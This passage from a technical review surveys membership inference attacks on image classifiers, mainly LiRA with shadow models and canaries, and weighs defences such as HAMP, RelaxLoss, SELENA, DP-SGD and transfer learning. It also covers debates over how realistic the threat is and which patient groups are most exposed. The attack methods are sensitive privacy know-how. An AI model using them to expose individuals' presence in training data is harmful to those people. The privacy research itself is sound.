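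Testing two of these defences required a new attack. HAMP's random confidences hide the signal that LiRA uses, much as MemGuard's altered ones do, so the attacker must rely on predicted classes. Aerni and colleagues submitted 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and noted which ones the model classified correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the shadow models' predictions, then used this pattern to predict membership. Across all images, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

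For self-supervised learning, the attack targets the encoder, which does most of the memorising. The encoder learns to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, and the features are more similar for images it trained on. The attacker alters an image in two random ways, measures the similarity between the two sets of features, averages this over six repeats and uses the result as LiRA's score. On MoCo, this raised the share of members found from 2.0% to 23.6%. The attacker needs access to the encoder for this; with only the final classifier's outputs, the share was 3.6%.

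The other three defences faced ordinary LiRA. Aerni and colleagues tried to find a stronger attack on data-free distillation but did not succeed.

They also chose canaries to suit each defence. Wrong labels hardly affect a network that learns most of its features without labels. The self-supervised models predicted the wrong label assigned to a mislabelled training image only 1.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So the canaries for these models were 500 photographs from a separate collection, ImageNet, each from a different class.

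SELENA has a proof that the outputs used to train the final network on an image reveal nothing about that image's own membership. The proof doesn't cover what those outputs reveal about similar images. If a bird labelled "aeroplane" has a near-duplicate with the right label, SELENA labels the near-duplicate using networks that didn't train on it, but some of them may have trained on the mislabelled bird. Those networks pass the wrong label on to the final network. The true-positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% when they had correctly labelled duplicates. Each duplicate was in the training data only half the time, which kept the rate near 50%. CIFAR-10 contains a few such pairs.

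The table gives the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

| Defence | Test accuracy | All images, ordinary LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
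| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |

Data-free distillation looked like the best of these defences in the standard test but was one of the worst on canaries, even though the student model was never trained on private images. For RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, both columns use the same attack, so the whole increase in measured leakage comes from testing exposed records. For HAMP and self-supervised learning, part of the increase comes from the stronger attack.

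The canaries show how these defences affect records that are about as unusual as possible, but not how many real images are equally exposed, because Aerni and colleagues compared canaries with real images one by one only on undefended networks. They also used only CIFAR-10.

### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

Developers of such defences usually claim better accuracy than DP-SGD for similar protection. Aerni and colleagues found that none of the five original evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They argue that a defence without a privacy guarantee should beat DP-SGD trained with so little noise that DP-SGD's guarantee is worthless, but doesn't need to beat DP-SGD at a strict privacy budget.

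They therefore trained such models, using known improvements to DP-SGD. For example, they averaged each image's gradient over eight altered copies before clipping and kept a running average of the weights. The canaries were mislabelled images, ImageNet photographs or uniform images, and the last column gives the result for whichever kind leaked most:

| Noise multiplier | ε | Test accuracy | All images | Canaries |
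|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.00625 | about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.003125 | about 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Any of these values of ε would permit a perfect attack. Yet the first model was as accurate as HAMP, the most protective of the five defences, and exposed a tenth as many canaries. The second was more accurate than HAMP and exposed a third as many canaries.

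Raising DP-SGD's accuracy by less than one more percentage point increased the share of canaries found from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was then more accurate and leaked less than DP-SGD, though it still exposed more than half its canaries. Feldman's argument may explain why no method did well here. To classify the last few per cent of test images, a network may have to memorise similar rare images in its training data.

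DP-SGD gives no useful guarantee at these settings, so the evidence for it is LiRA's limited success, though Aerni and colleagues knew of no better attack on the finished model. They also didn't separate the effect of clipping from that of the noise.

### LiRA against models that overfit less

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's strength, because the target models were far too confident on their training data and the attacker had information that real attackers lack. They repeated the attack with 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the shopping records.

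The models were trained in up to three ways. The standard method for images used mirror images, random crops, blanked-out squares and ordinary weight decay. Training against overfitting added rotation, colour changes, patches pasted in from other images, dropout and stronger weight decay. For the shopping records, where image alterations don't apply, it used only dropout and stronger weight decay. Transfer learning started from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it for five passes over the data with similar precautions.

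Jebreel and Sánchez also made the attacker's task more realistic. Earlier evaluations usually set the threshold with the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. In their evaluation, the attacker used the median of the thresholds that worked on the shadow models. They then calculated precision for cases where only one candidate in ten, or one in a hundred, is a member.

In the table, the loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The share of members found is measured at the older, more generous threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is measured at the realistic threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, when one candidate in ten is a member.

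| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 93.7% |
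| CIFAR-100 | Transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 89.5% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 71.8% |
| Traffic signs | Transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 32.5% |
| Shopping records | Standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 98.8% |
| Shopping records | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 81.1% |

Transfer learning made every image model more accurate and less leaky, which few other defences do. The attack's precision fell partly because thresholds from the shadow models no longer suited the target model. For CIFAR-10 models trained with measures against overfitting, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets.

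The table understates the leakage that remained. LiRA can also use the same spread for every record instead of estimating one for each, and this version worked better on the CIFAR-10 models that overfitted less. It identified 3.5% of members after training against overfitting and 0.8% after transfer learning. With the realistic threshold, which an attacker can set without the target's membership labels, it identified 0.64% of members of the model trained against overfitting, or about 160 of 25,000 training images, with an average precision of 96.7%.

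The loss ratio is a useful warning sign, but a low ratio doesn't show that a model is safe. Across 41 sets of training choices, the ratio's logarithm correlated at 0.77 with the share of members found. Jebreel and Sánchez describe models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable, but the standard shopping model had a ratio of 1.7 and still exposed 4.5% of its members.

They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images as vulnerable in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. A developer who protected only the images flagged in one run would therefore miss many others. The ranking of images by vulnerability was steadier. Of the 500 most vulnerable images in each run, 134 were the same in all 12 runs, when chance alone would give none. Most of the others dropped only slightly in the ranking. Some images seem to be inherently vulnerable,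 but for many near the threshold, being flagged depends on randomness in training.

### Whether the attacks threaten anyone

In a critical review, Jebreel and colleagues question whether the published attacks matter outside the laboratory. They examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset from 13 papers. The papers gave enough information to judge overfitting for 37 combinations, and 27 of those had a gap of more than ten percentage points between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy was known for 50 combinations, but only 12 of those came within 5% of the best published model. Sixteen of the 61 met the review's standard of 95% precision.

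The review concludes that differential privacy and similar defences reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies. In healthcare, it argues, losing even one percentage point of accuracy could mean missed diagnoses of rare diseases. It recommends changing the data instead, for example by training on a sample of the population or by ensuring that people with similar known attributes have different confidential ones.

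These criticisms fit much of the early research, but two of the standards are debatable. Under the review's standards, an attack takes too much computation if it trains two or more extra models. Jebreel and Sánchez needed 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, compared with about seven minutes for one target model, but they used the same shadow models to test all 50,000 images. An attacker checking many people would therefore need little computation per person. The accuracy standard is also strict. The best CIFAR-10 model in the review reaches 99.5%, so a model needs about 94.5% to count as competitive. The model that Jebreel and Sánchez trained to limit overfitting narrowly misses this threshold, and their transfer-learning model meets it.

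The review's argument that someone else might match the known attributes applies mainly to attackers who want to learn a confidential attribute. The review also recognises that membership alone can reveal a secret, for example when everyone in the training data was in an addiction treatment programme.

### Two different questions

Aerni and colleagues ask how often an attacker can identify an especially exposed record, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez ask what share of all members an attacker can identify and how reliable the accusations are. They can both be right about the same model. If an attack always identifies the 50 especially exposed records among 25,000 members and no others, its success rate on those records is 100%, but it identifies only 0.2% of all members.

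In Aerni and colleagues' experiments with RelaxLoss, LiRA found 2.2% of members overall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, slightly less than on the CIFAR-10 model that Jebreel and Sánchez trained against overfitting. For the canaries, the true-positive rate was 74.1%. If one candidate in ten is a member, these rates give a precision of 71% overall and 99% for the canaries. Rare membership weakens accusations against typical records much more than accusations against exposed ones, but if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the precision for the canaries still falls to 88%. Aerni and colleagues set their threshold with known members, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

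Neither group ran the other's test. Planting canaries in the models trained against overfitting, or in those trained with transfer learning, would show whether these methods protect unusual records or only lower average leakage. The results for RelaxLoss suggest that raising the training loss is not enough to protect unusual records. Transfer learning might protect them better, because a pretrained network has less to learn from each record and trains on it only a few times.

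### Who is exposed

Exposed records are spread unevenly among people. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) studied groups that contradict a misleading pattern in the training data. In one set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network learns to use the background. It then tends to misclassify waterbirds on land, and can fit those in its training data only by memorising them. Test accuracy was 81% overall but 34% in one such group.

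Zhang and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to five datasets and ran LiRA separately on each group within them. In the bird dataset, at a false-positive rate of about 3%, the attack found around ten times as many members in the most exposed group as in a group that fits the pattern. The difference was also about tenfold for photographs of celebrities, and fourfold for two text datasets. Starting from a pretrained network therefore does not make the risk equal across groups. The exact ratios are uncertain because the attacks used only 16 or 32 shadow models.

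The fifth dataset, satellite images in 62 classes, showed no such difference at first. When Zhang and colleagues merged the classes into 16 and then four, average leakage fell, but for one group the attack still found about 6% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An auditor who checked only the average would have missed that this group's leakage had not fallen.

Methods that make a network fairer did not reliably protect the exposed records. One such method minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, which improves accuracy for that group. Zhang and colleagues found that these methods make predictions depend less on the misleading pattern but don't stop the network from memorising the unusual records. Differentially private training of a pretrained network protected the most exposed group when the privacy guarantee was strict, but it reduced accuracy.

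The same unevenness appears among patients. In June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published an audit of medical models in *Nature*, covering seven large clinical datasets of medical images, heart recordings and electronic health records. 赵 (2026) reports in *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险* that attacks on individual patients succeeded almost without error. Groups with few patients in the data were disproportionately vulnerable, including people with rare diseases, ethnic minorities and people of lower socioeconomic status. Attacks also succeeded more often on larger models. Knolle and colleagues call for risk assessments that consider individual patients and for strict controls on access to vulnerable models.

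Belonging to one of these groups doesn't by itself make a patient identifiable. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes a large audit of medical imaging models, probably the same one, in which the risk was concentrated in a small tail of patients. Some groups were over-represented in that tail, partly because they were small. A patient from a small group has fewer similar patients in the data, so the model has to learn more from that patient's own record. If this explains the higher risk, adding records from similar patients could lower the risk to each.
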